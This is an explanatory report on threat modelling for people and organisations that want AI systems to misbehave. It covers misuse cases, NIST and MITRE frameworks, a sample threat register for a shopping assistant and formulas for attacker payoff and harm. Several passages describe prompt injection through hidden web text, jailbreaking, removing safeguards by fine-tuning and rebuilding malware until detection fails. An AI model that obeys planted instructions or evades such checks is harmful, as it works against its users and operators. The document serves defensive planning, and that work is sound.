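# Planning for people and organisations that want an AI system to misbehave

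## What it means to have an incentive to make an AI system misbehave

An artificial intelligence (AI) system misbehaves when it does something its developer forbids, or when it works against its legitimate users or the public. Much misbehaviour is accidental, but some happens because a person or an organisation gains from it. For example, a fraudster may want help writing to victims, a seller may want a favourable verdict on a product, and a dismissed employee may want revenge. Developers who plan for these people and organisations try to work out who they are, what each would do, and which safeguards (technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit misbehaviour) would stop them or at least make the attempt not worth the effort.

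Misuse means using one's own access to an AI system to get help with something harmful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one case, a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The people behind it ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and also posed as law enforcement officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets, support fake dating profiles, and make pictures of forged passports and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. Some also used it for office work, such as drafting internal announcements. OpenAI banned the accounts. It could not establish how much the victims lost, though the scammers' conversations mentioned individuals who had lost thousands of dollars.

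In the other case, the actor didn't need an account with the AI system. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page with hidden instructions meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The advertisement offered military glasses at fake discounts, according to AI Productivity, a website that covered the finding. This is manipulation, which means changing what an AI system reads, learns or is told so that it acts against its developer or its users. The technique, prompt injection, places instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user.

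In misuse, the system serves the person giving the orders, and the losses usually fall on third parties. In manipulation, the actor targets somebody else's system, and the people who run or rely on it are among those harmed. Jailbreaking, which means rewording a forbidden request until the system complies, is a method of misuse because the user wants help with a project of their own. It still resembles manipulation, since the user is also telling the system something to make it act against its developer.

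### Prompts, weights, agents and classifiers

A system like ChatGPT is built around a model, a program that produces text (or images, or computer code) in response to an input. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. They can also fine-tune it, which means adjusting the weights by further training on new data. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that fine-tuning can, among other things, remove safeguards. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do very little to take them back.

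A prompt is the input a model receives when somebody uses it. It commonly contains standing instructions from the developer, the user's request, and any documents or web pages the request involves. The model receives all of this as one body of text. Prompt injection works because models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read.

An agent is an AI system that can take actions such as browsing, running programs, sending messages or spending money, often through many steps without a person approving each one. Manipulating an agent is more valuable than manipulating a chatbot, because the manipulator gets an action rather than only text. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, describes a website that imitated the documentation of a software library. It contained hidden text meant to make AI coding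 assistants pay when they came looking for technical help. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found the site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* explains that its makers had also tried to raise its search ranking so that agents would be more likely to find it.

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless". Developers use classifiers to catch misuse in users' requests and models' answers, and NIST advises backing them with human review. Other organisations use classifiers to make decisions about people and content, such as which posts to remove or which advertisements to accept. In both uses, somebody may benefit when the classifier is wrong.

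### Actors and what they need

An actor is any person, group or organisation, from a lone prankster to a state intelligence service, that may try to make an AI system misbehave. An actor's incentive is whatever it gains from the misbehaviour, such as money, power, attention, revenge or a favourable decision. Its capability is the skill, tools, money and time it can put into an attempt. Its opportunity is a route to the system, such as an account, a web page the system will read, a form the system will score, or a job with access to the system's training.

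A serious attempt to make an AI system misbehave needs incentive, capability and opportunity. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could send a car into the oncoming lane. The researchers had the capability and the opportunity but nothing to gain from a crash, so nobody got hurt. The seller of military glasses had an incentive and could write the hidden text, but would have had no opportunity if the advertising platform had used only human reviewers, who would never have seen it.

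Lack of capability used to rule out many people who had the other two, but it now rules out fewer because an AI system can supply the missing skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals out for money and a state espionage operator who each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This gain is called uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with the AI system than without it. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they are evidence of what a single operator can now do, but not of how many do it. Still, an actor's lack of skill is now a weak reason for leaving them out of a plan.

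According to NIST, misuse risk depends partly on the motivations, resources and constraints of the people who might misuse a model, as well as on the model itself. Two developers with equally capable models may therefore face quite different risks. So NIST asks developers to write threat profiles, which link an actor to the steps it must complete, the help the AI gives at each step and the resulting harm.

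### How an opponent differs from an accident

Engineers often judge a system by its average error rate. If p(x) is the chance that the system misbehaves on input x, and q(x) is the share of ordinary use that x makes up, then the average error rate is the sum of q(x) · p(x) over all inputs. This is the right figure for accidents, because people encounter a weak input only as often as it turns up in ordinary use. But an opponent chooses x, so the relevant figure becomes the largest p(x) among the inputs the opponent can reach. That figure may be close to 1 even when the average is one in a thousand, because ordinary users rarely type the weak inputs.

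Even an opponent who doesn't know where to look can succeed by trying many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.001, this probability is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Real attempts are not independent. A safeguard with no weakness within the opponent's reach will hold however often they try. But where there is a weakness, opponents learn from near misses, and once they find an input that works, they can reuse it and share it.

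On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American and learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. The company had some reason to be confident, because Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. Within hours, according to an article kept on file by the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports of harm from AI, a post on the message board 4chan linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many of them took advantage of the fact that Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to repeat. Others noticed and joined in, as BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* recounts, and word spread to a second board, 8chan. Tay also wrote offensive tweets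 without being told what to say; when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that it was made up. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. *AI Fails* (Rotner, Hodge and Danley, 2020) observes that Tay had met its learning objective. People whose incentive was amusement and attention, and whose opportunity was a free Twitter account, needed almost no capability to make a working system misbehave. Xiaoice's record was very weak evidence of how such a chatbot would fare among people who wanted it to fail.

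Unlike a software bug, an opponent also responds to repairs, looking for another route when one is closed. Anthropic describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious software. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. The group was evading a malware signature rather than a safeguard on Claude, but the same process could be used against an AI system's filters. Anthropic says only that capable adversaries can "at least in theory" get round detections faster than defenders write them.

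AI models are hard to repair. NIST noted in January 2025 that models trained to decline harmful requests would often comply once somebody reframed the request or added text to it. Hoffmann adds that a defence against one attack often gives no protection against other attacks of the same class, and concludes that developers should assume some part of the system will fail and build in redundancy. NIST similarly advises developers to leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect the model to pose in the real world. This margin can allow for what opponents learn after release.

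Average error rates are still useful. They predict accidental harm and measure how often a safeguard gets in the way of honest users. A low rate also makes blind searching for failures slower and more expensive, and an actor who stands to gain fifty dollars will not spend a month on it. But the rate is a poor guide to safety unless we also consider who is searching and how much effort finding a failure is worth to them.

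### Breaking in and abusing access

NIST distinguishes unauthorised access to a model from unauthorised use of it. In unauthorised access, an actor gets into a system it has been given no access to, or obtains the weights, code or other information that would let it recreate the model. In unauthorised use, an actor abuses access it legitimately has, for example by jailbreaking the model or breaking its terms of service.

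Misuse, as defined above, is unauthorised use, which doesn't require unauthorised access. The Cambodian network sent requests to OpenAI through accounts, as customers do, without breaking into anything there. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report, by contrast, stole a victim's API key (the credential a company's software uses to call an AI model and pay for it) and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks. After gaining unauthorised access, they behaved much like any other misuser.

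The distinction matters because different safeguards apply. Encryption, restrictions on who may handle the weights, and rules that require two people to approve an action all protect against intruders. They don't stop a paying customer with bad intentions, so a developer also needs refusals, monitoring and the power to close accounts. If anyone may download a model's weights, nobody needs to break in to get them, and protection depends entirely on what the developer did before release.

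Manipulation fits NIST's scheme less neatly because the scheme was designed to cover people who want to use a model's abilities. Someone who plants text on a web page reaches the AI system through a channel open to everyone, without breaking in or being given access. Restricting accounts will not close that channel.

### Intent among the six mechanisms of AI harm

Actors with an incentive account for only part of the harm from AI. In a study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann identifies six mechanisms by which AI harm occurs. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a new random sample of 200.

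| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Who intends it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | The developer, and generally the user |
| AI misuse | Someone turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | The user or operator |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does, extracts its secrets or halts it | The attacker |
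| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased results | Nobody |
| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising the system miss its errors or defer to them | Nobody |
| Integration harm | A system that works as intended does damage in the setting where it operates | Nobody |

A developer facing outsiders with an incentive to make its system misbehave is mainly concerned with misuse and attacks, while harm by design arises when the system's own owner is the one acting. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier survey, drew much the same boundary. It covered cases in which someone "deploys AI technology or compromises an AI system" to undermine another's security, and left unintended harm to the literature on AI safety.

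Hoffmann's definition of "misuse" is broader than the one above. It includes the antisemitic groups who labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search returned them for that phrase, and the users who reported TikTok videos en masse to make the platform's moderation algorithm remove them. Both groups changed an AI system's inputs to change its behaviour, so they are manipulators in the sense used here. Hoffmann also classes jailbreaking as an attack, whereas NIST calls it unauthorised use. The disagreement is about labels, but anyone comparing counts of "misuse" from different sources should check what each one includes.

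In the random sample, AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents, and most incidents were unintentional. These figures probably understate intent somewhat, because intent ranges from unforeseeable through negligent and reckless to deliberate, and Hoffmann treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. The database's reliance on journalism may have the opposite effect, since journalism favours striking stories and deliberate abuse is often striking. In a further 48 incidents somebody plainly meant harm, but outsiders could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one to cause harm.

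Most of the attacks in the database were experiments that harmed nobody. Hidden instructions on web pages have since become a practical concern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's scans found a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026, although the researchers saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Hoffmann points out that intent gives planners one advantage, because a developer can aim countermeasures at a motivated actor. OpenAI could ban the scam network's accounts and pass what it knew to other companies. Hoffmann's examples of integration harm include a scheduling algorithm at Starbucks that left employees with erratic hours and unpredictable pay, and in that case there was no such actor to ban.

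## How developers find out who has a motive

A developer can design a safeguard against a scammer or a dishonest seller only if somebody on the team has thought of them. Most methods for identifying such actors come from computer security and follow the same basic procedure. The team lists what the system can output or do, then works out what could go wrong with each item and who would gain. It then records each of those actors' motive, resources and access, which are roughly the incentive, capability and opportunity described above.

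Suppose a company is developing a shopping assistant that reads sellers' pages and customer reviews, remembers its user's preferences, and can pay with a saved card. The ratings of its opponents below are illustrative judgements.

### Asking who gains

The assistant ranks and describes products, stores facts about its user, gives shops an address and card details, and spends money. It also reads text written by strangers, who can use that text to manipulate it.

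If the assistant recommends a poor product, its seller gains, and if it buries a good one, a rival gains. If it wrongly records that the user likes one brand of trainers, that brand may gain on every later purchase, which makes the assistant's memory a more valuable target than any single recommendation. If it reveals what it has stored, an identity thief gains, and so might an abusive former partner who wants the user's new address. If it pays a shop that doesn't exist, a fraudster gains. Hardly anybody gains when it orders the wrong size, so the team can leave that to ordinary quality control.

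Developers can also find motives by asking who loses when the assistant works properly. A shop that profits from fees added at the checkout would lose customers if an assistant compared full prices. Its owners may not think of themselves as attackers, and a team looking for criminals would miss them.

*Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) gives sample questions that risk managers at the chipmaker Intel could ask the people who run a system. The questions cover which asset matters most and why, how easily a malicious insider could affect it, and how much skill somebody would need to damage it. The people answering often know things that the AI team doesn't. For example, staff who handle refunds will know which frauds sellers already try.

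### Motives

Intel's library contains standard descriptions of people who might harm the company's information, such as the competitor, the disgruntled employee and the "mobster". It originally left out motive, because Intel's analysts thought that whether an attacker wanted fame or money made no difference to the defence. Casey (2015), in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, explains why they changed their minds. A mobster generally takes only what converts easily to cash, whereas somebody after notoriety ignores anything the public won't notice. A spy who believes in a cause may work quietly for years, but a vandal looking for excitement soon loses interest. Knowing the motive can even suggest a way to remove the threat, such as counselling an angry employee before the situation gets worse.

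Casey lists ten motives:

- accident, where somebody causes harm without meaning to
- coercion, where somebody acts under threat or blackmail
- disgruntlement, a wish to avenge a perceived wrong
- dominance, an attempt to assert superiority over somebody else
- ideology
- notoriety
- organisational gain, an advantage over a competitor
- personal financial gain
- personal satisfaction, which includes curiosity, thrills and crimes of passion
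- unpredictability, where the act has no reason that its victims can identify

Accident doesn't apply here, because someone who causes harm by mistake has no motive for it. The other motives are useful mainly as prompts. A developer planning a shopping assistant will think of financial gain without help, but may think of an abusive former partner only after seeing dominance on the list. Coercion suggests an engineer who is being blackmailed by a criminal. Casey warns that coercion can turn even employees whom colleagues consider above reproach, such as executives, against their employer.

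Intel's team was surprised by how much an organisation's motive can differ from the motives of the people who work for it. Casey argues that the organisation's motive determines the target, while the individual's motive shapes what that person does. For example, a shop owner who wants sales might pay a freelancer, who wants the fee, to plant hidden text on the shop's pages. A threat to drop the shop from the assistant's results would worry the owner far more than the freelancer, who has other clients.

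There is little evidence that any of this improves a plan. The earlier paper estimates that the library cut the time for one risk assessment in manufacturing by 30%, because participants spent less time agreeing on definitions. The later one advertises a 60% cut in risk management time. Neither figure measures whether the assessors found the right actors. In 2016 Casey said that the US Department of Homeland Security was using the library, which suggests that security professionals find it convenient.

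### Resources and access

The library describes each actor by eight attributes: whether it means harm, whether it has inside access, what outcome it wants, how far it will break the law, its resources, its skill, what it does to the asset, and how hard it tries to hide. Intel counts 22 of these archetypes, though the tables list only 21. Casey strongly recommends starting from the attributes, because people have preconceptions about names. For example, a team that asks whether "hackers" care about shopping may decide they don't, but if it asks who can write text the assistant reads, it has to include every seller and reviewer.

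The library needs some adapting for AI. Intel built it to protect information and equipment, so each actor in it aims to copy, take, destroy or injure an asset, or doesn't care which. A seller who wants an AI system to recommend their product first has none of these aims, so a team should add an objective such as influencing a decision.

For rating actors, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which deals with information systems in general, has three scales of five levels each.

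| Level and value | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (10) | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can keep up continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function | Studies one organisation persistently, down to particular staff and suppliers, and learns from earlier attacks |
| High (8) | Sophisticated, with significant resources; can mount several coordinated attacks | Wants to impede critical parts of a core function, now or later; very concerned to avoid detection | Studies one organisation persistently, including key staff |
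| Moderate (5) | Moderate expertise and resources; can mount several attacks | Wants particular sensitive information or a foothold in the system; concerned to avoid detection | Uses public information to pursue particular valuable organisations |
| Low (2) | Limited expertise and resources | Wants sensitive information or disruption; unconcerned about detection | Takes opportunities within a class of valuable organisations |
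| Very low (0) | Very limited expertise and resources | Wants to disrupt or deface; unconcerned about detection | May have no particular target |

The intent scale combines how much damage an adversary wants to do with how carefully it hides, and is mostly written for adversaries who break in. Our seller hides its text carefully but doesn't break in or want to harm the company, so it fits none of the levels. NIST expects organisations to tailor the scales. For the shopping assistant, it makes more sense to rate intent by how much harm an actor will accept to get what it wants, and to let targeting cover individual users as well as organisations.

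The numbers are less precise than they look, because NIST also gives each level a range out of 100, and "moderate" runs from 21 to 79. Two actors with the same rating can therefore be very different. Averaging the three ratings would be a mistake, because many adversaries show a mixture of levels, as Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart observe in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* The former partner has almost no technical skill but has one fixed target and may still know the password. Averaging would make this person look like a medium threat to everybody.

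NIST also lets organisations stop considering an attack if they have not identified an adversary capable of it. This is riskier now that an AI system can supply skills that an adversary lacks.

To work out what an actor would have to do, a team can consult *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American nonprofit MITRE still updates. The 2026 version groups techniques under 16 tactics, or goals, such as reconnaissance, initial access, stealing credentials and impact. It labels techniques "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which gives a rough idea of how far each has moved from theory into practice.

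ATLAS includes a technique, labelled "realized", in which attackers acquire public models similar to their target and use them to tailor the attack. A seller could do the same by testing hidden text on a free model at home until it works. The shopping assistant's developer would see none of these tests in its logs, and MITRE notes that offline preparation is difficult to counter.

ATLAS is less helpful on who would attack and why. It also leans towards network intrusion, since 14 of its 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A team should therefore identify the actors first, then use ATLAS to fill in the steps of their attacks.

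### Writing a threat profile

NIST recommends compiling this information into threat profiles before training a model. Practice 1.2 of its guide to misuse risk sets out the four parts mentioned earlier (actor, tasks, the model's help with each task, and harm). The guide concerns powerful general-purpose models and threats to public safety, so it doesn't cover a shopping assistant, but the format works just as well for one.

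A criminal group that sets up fake shops, for example, has to build a convincing site, get the assistant to find it and choose it over real shops, receive the payment, and move the money before a bank reverses the transaction. The assistant makes it much easier for the group to get chosen and paid, because the group no longer has to fool a person who might notice an odd web address. It doesn't help with building the site or moving the money. Shoppers lose money, and the company pays refunds and loses business.

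By breaking the scheme into tasks, the developer can see where to intervene. Its own system chooses the shop and makes the payment, so its safeguards belong there, while banks are better placed to stop the money moving. NIST likewise says of misuse in general that a model often helps with only some of the tasks, and that existing controls elsewhere may matter more to the real risk.

NIST suggests that developers document the list of profiles, how they selected the profiles and judged that the list covered enough, and how they will update it. Somebody who joins the team later can then see which actors the team considered and rejected.

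This advice has apparently never got past the draft stage. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft in January 2025, invited comments until 15 March of that year. The draft was still on NIST's list of current drafts on 2 March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also includes the first draft from 2024, which the second replaced. Later that month, in a slide on evaluations from a presentation on its AI work, NIST (2026) named three other publications in the same numbered series and some forthcoming guidelines on agent security, but not the misuse guide. Given the slide's subject, that isn't conclusive either, but there was no sign of a final version as of March 2026. The draft status makes little practical difference, since NIST always meant the guidelines to be voluntary.

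Some people find profiles hard to keep in mind while designing a product. Intel planned to develop its archetypes into personas, which are invented individuals like those product designers use to picture their customers. A persona for the shopping assistant might be Colin, who sells phone chargers on a thin margin. A freelancer has offered to make AI assistants prefer his listing for $80 a month. Colin hasn't asked how it works, and he would cancel at once if he thought he might lose his main sales channel. A designer can easily ask what Colin would do with a new feature. But the details that make him memorable are made up, and a vivid persona can lead designers to mistake guesses for facts, so it helps to mark which details are based on evidence.

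### A register for the shopping assistant

This register lists the actors, with numbers for each one's capability, intent and targeting. The numbers use NIST's values, with the changes described above.

| Actor | What it wants the assistant to do | Motive | Access | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Recommend its product over better ones | Organisational gain | Its own product pages | 5, 2, 2 |
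| Rival seller | Bury a competitor's product | Organisational gain | Customer reviews | 2, 5, 5 |
| Fake-shop group | Pay for goods that don't exist | Personal financial gain | New web pages that the assistant may find | 5, 8, 2 |
| Card thief | Buy goods for resale with stolen cards | Personal financial gain | Ordinary user accounts | 5, 5, 2 |
| Abusive former partner | Reveal an address or recent purchases | Dominance | A device or password the couple once shared | 0, 8, 10 |
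| Prankster | Do something absurd or offensive that others will share | Notoriety | A free account or a product page | 2, 0, 2 |
| Bribed or angry employee | Favour or punish particular sellers | Personal financial gain or disgruntlement | Ranking settings and stored data | 8, 5, 10 |
| The company's own managers | Rank by commission while claiming to serve the user | Organisational gain | Every setting | 10, 2, 10 |

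NIST's template for such a register has a column for the source of information, and filling it in honestly shows which rows are backed by reported cases. The seller resembles the advertiser of military glasses, the fake-shop group resembles the people who used a site to tell coding assistants to pay, and the prankster resembles the people who provoked Tay. The other five rows are based on reasoning about who would gain. They might still be right, but the team should be less confident in them and look for evidence.

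The template also has a column for whether an actor is in scope. A state intelligence service might want the home addresses of officials who use the assistant. A small company could reasonably decide that it can't defend against such a service, but it should list the service as out of scope and record why, so that somebody can revisit the decision if government employees start using the product.

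The company's own managers are the easiest entry in the register to forget. NIST's list of adversaries includes insiders, competitors, suppliers, partners and customers, but not the organisation doing the assessment. The people compiling the register also work for those managers, so there is good reason to have an outsider read it.

### Evidence and coverage

To inform threat profiles, NIST recommends using real data, case studies and expert opinion. It also recommends studying "proxy models", which are existing models with capabilities similar to those of the planned model. Developers should look at how often people misuse these proxies, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards hold up. Widely used and well-studied proxies should count the most, but much weaker models can also be informative, because if a weak model already poses a risk, developers should measure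 that risk in a stronger one. For the shopping assistant, the proxies would be earlier agents that browse and buy. Price-comparison sites are also worth studying, since sellers had reasons to game them long before AI agents existed.

Threat intelligence, meaning information about what attackers are currently doing, comes from security companies, governments and a developer's own records of banned accounts. Like incident reports, it covers only the actors that somebody noticed. A seller whose hidden text works without anyone noticing won't appear in either. So a lack of reported cases is reassuring only if the developer would have expected to detect them.

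Known attackers also get uneven attention. Casey describes a "TV news effect", in which the most publicised attackers look like the biggest threat and take up too much of the budget. Intel responded by involving nearly two dozen senior experts with backgrounds in corporate IT, product security, law enforcement, government security agencies and physical security. A similar group for the shopping assistant might include a payment-fraud investigator, someone who has worked in online marketing and someone who supports victims of domestic abuse. I expect the marketer to spot sellers' tricks that a security engineer would not think of.

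NIST asks the team to describe how it judged its coverage, but Practice 1.2 contains no test for coverage. One simple check is a grid of the system's capabilities against NIST's types of adversary. For each empty cell, the team must either name an actor or explain why it is left empty. Another is to set aside some known incidents while drawing up the register, then see whether the register includes the actors behind them.

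A third check is to have two groups list actors separately. If one group lists *a* actors, the other lists *b*, and *m* actors appear on both lists, then *a* × *b* / *m* estimates the total, including actors that neither group thought of. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. With lists of 12 and 10 and 8 actors in common, the groups have found 14 between them and the estimate is 15. With only 4 in common, they have found 18 and the estimate is 30, which is a clear sign that they should keep looking. The formula assumes that the groups think independently and that all actors are equally easy to think of. Colleagues share blind spots, which usually makes the estimate too low, so an estimate close to the number found is only weak evidence that few actors are missing.

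Casey keeps "unpredictable" on the list of motives partly because no check will catch everything. The example given is a small anarchist group that began shooting at nanotechnology scientists in 2012. The group believed the scientists were working on implants that would let governments monitor people's thoughts. The scientists' employers had probably prepared for threats to chief executives, but had no practical way to foresee these attacks.

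### Starting from actors or from capabilities

A sceptical developer might call all this guesswork, because nobody on the team has met the fake-shop group and a different team could easily have rated it 2, 5 and 5. But the developer can test what its own system does. On this view, the developer should start planning from the system's capabilities and put a safeguard on each dangerous one, whoever might use it.

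NIST concedes part of the objection, acknowledging that organisations may be unable to simulate the time, resources or niche expertise of a real malicious actor, and that realistic imitation can be dangerous or unethical. Commenting on the first draft for the software trade association SIIA, Abbate and Lekas said NIST was right to acknowledge challenges such as the difficulty of profiling malicious actors. They wanted NIST to label as "aspirational" any recommendation that depends on future research.

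Limits on what an assistant can do also work against actors nobody listed. If the assistant must ask its user before spending more than $100, both the fake-shop group and a criminal the team never imagined can steal less per purchase. The limit also reduces the cost of honest mistakes.

But estimating capabilities also involves guesswork. NIST warns that capabilities are hard to predict before training, and that performance on one task may be poor evidence about performance on another, even when the two look related. Abbate and Lekas mainly complained that the draft relied on an immature science of measuring misuse risk. That immaturity is as much a problem for anyone who starts from capabilities.

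One capability can need different safeguards against different actors. NIST's example is the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways, so each needs its own profile. The same is true of the shopping assistant's ability to pay. Checking that a shop is genuine helps against the fake-shop group but not against the card thief, who buys from real shops. Checking that the card belongs to the account holder stops some card thieves, but not a seller whose hidden text persuades the assistant to buy an inferior kettle with the user's own card. The $100 limit doesn't stop the seller either, since kettles cost less than that. A developer who had only listed "can make payments" as a dangerous capability could easily have set that limit and added no other safeguard.

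Developers can use the two approaches together, as NIST's draft does. They forecast capabilities, write threat profiles based on them, match safeguards to capabilities, and refine those safeguards as the profiles change. They should give the profiles more weight when a safeguard places a greater burden on honest users. The spending limit burdens them little and helps against almost anybody, so the company can adopt it without knowing who will try to misuse the system. The card check will annoy people who shop with a spouse's card, so the company needs some reason to expect the card thief before imposing it.

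## Estimating which actors will act and how much harm they could do

A register lists the actors who might gain if an AI system misbehaves. Few teams can defend against all of them at once, so a developer also needs to know which are likely to act and how much damage they would do. Where the motive is money, the developer can start by weighing the actor's expected gain against the cost, as the actor would.

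### When an attempt pays

An actor who cares only about expected profit will make an attempt when

*pV* − *C* − *qL* > 0

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the gain from success, *C* is the cost of trying, *q* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is the penalty. The penalty covers everything the actor would lose, including fines, closed accounts and seized proceeds.

Suppose the fake-shop group expects to make $10,000 from a shop that fools the shopping assistant. The shop costs $500 to set up and has a 20% chance of working. The group also has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost it $5,000. The expected gain is $2,000, and subtracting $500 for the set-up and $250 for the risk of getting caught leaves $1,250. The shop is therefore worth building for the group, which will probably go on to build another.

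Now suppose the company improves its checks. The chance of success falls to 5%, the cost of a convincing shop rises to $800, and the chance of getting caught doubles to 10%. The sum becomes $500 − $800 − $500, a loss of $800, so the group would do better to leave the assistant alone.

The developer can also change one term at a time. In this example, reducing only the chance of success makes the attempt lose $250. Raising only the cost leaves the group a profit of $950, and raising only the chance of getting caught leaves $1,000. The break-even chance of success is (*C* + *qL*) / *V*, which is 7.5% before the improvements and 13% after them. The break-even point is useful because the developer rarely knows *p* exactly, but may be able to tell whether it is above or below that point.

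Actors also compare an attempt with whatever else they could be doing. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that criminals are unlikely to use an AI system that is expensive and unreliable and writes malware no better than what they already have, even if it is technically capable of helping them. The paper cites Musser's cost model of a propaganda campaign, in which the savings from using a language model depended on how much of its output was usable and how likely the propagandists were to be discovered. So a positive result doesn't guarantee an attempt, because the actor may have a more profitable scheme that doesn't involve the AI system.

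### Expected harm and marginal harm

An actor's gain is a poor guide to the harm it does. In a ransomware scenario described below, a successful attack brings the criminals $165,000 on average and costs the victim a further $650,000 in recovery. Harm therefore needs its own formula:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × harm per success

Suppose 200 criminals use a general-purpose AI model to write fraudulent invoices. Each makes five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 1,000 attempts and 20 successes, so the expected harm is $1 million a year.

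Some of these 20 frauds would have succeeded with other tools. If 12 would have, the model accounts for the other eight, or $400,000. This is the marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what actors could already do, and NIST's guide to misuse risk covers only this part. It is also roughly the most that safeguards on the model can prevent, because criminals who can't use the model will commit the other 12 frauds with other tools.

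Subtracting successes works only if the model doesn't change the size of each fraud. If the 12 frauds would have cost $30,000 each without the model's more convincing invoices, the harm without the model is $360,000 and the marginal harm is $640,000. A safer method is to estimate all four terms with and without the model, then subtract the total without it from the total with it.

An estimate of marginal risk also depends on which other tools the model is compared with. If five developers each compare their own model with the other four, all five may report almost no marginal risk, even though there would be less fraud if none of the models helped. Developers should therefore say what they are comparing their models with.

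The two formulas are connected, since the first helps to predict the number of attempts in the second. If better safeguards halve the success rate to 1%, harm falls from $1 million to $500,000. If 80 of the 200 criminals then decide that the fraud no longer pays, it falls to $300,000. (Some of the 80 will commit fraud in other ways, which is why this figure overstates the benefit to society.)

### Evidence for each term

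Goldstein and Sastry's framework, published at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, is a way of collecting evidence about whether people will use a given system for a given malicious purpose. Its three stages are plausibility, performance and observed use.

At the plausibility stage, testers try to make the system do the harmful thing once. Success shows that the system can do it, but failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt, an extra tool or some fine-tuning may bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem and suggest a safety margin, so that a system that comes close to doing the task counts as able to do it.

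The performance stage is about how well, how cheaply and how reliably the system does the task compared with the alternatives. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it was not evidence of uplift. Later studies that measured uplift had less clear results. Those studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they offer little reassurance now. Kreps and Kriner ran a more informative test, sending letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often. For someone who wants to fake public opinion, using a language model therefore means a much lower *C* for almost the same *p*.

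Observed use means finding out which actors use the system, what for, and how often. It corrects a mistake that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will do what the analysts would do in their place. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals, who used encryption to hide their activities from the police. A developer could make the same kind of mistake by preparing for terrorists to ask for a chemical recipe when they actually use the model to plan travel and communications.

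Roughly, the first stage shows whether *p* is above zero, the second gives estimates of *p* and *C* and a comparison with other tools, and the third gives the number of actors and attempts. A developer can complete the first two before release, but has to rely on proxy models for the third until its own model is in use.

### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates every term in the harm formula for nine kinds of cyberattack. The attackers range in capability from an amateur with up to $1,000, who breaks into a company's email and changes the payment details on an invoice, to a state conducting espionage. The other kinds of attack are data theft with bought passwords, the theft and sale of login details, overwhelming a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large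 companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

The researchers began with a scenario in which attackers get no real help from AI. Their example is a gang of about ten people that breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals their data and encrypts the originals.

| Factor | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs carrying out this attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
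| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
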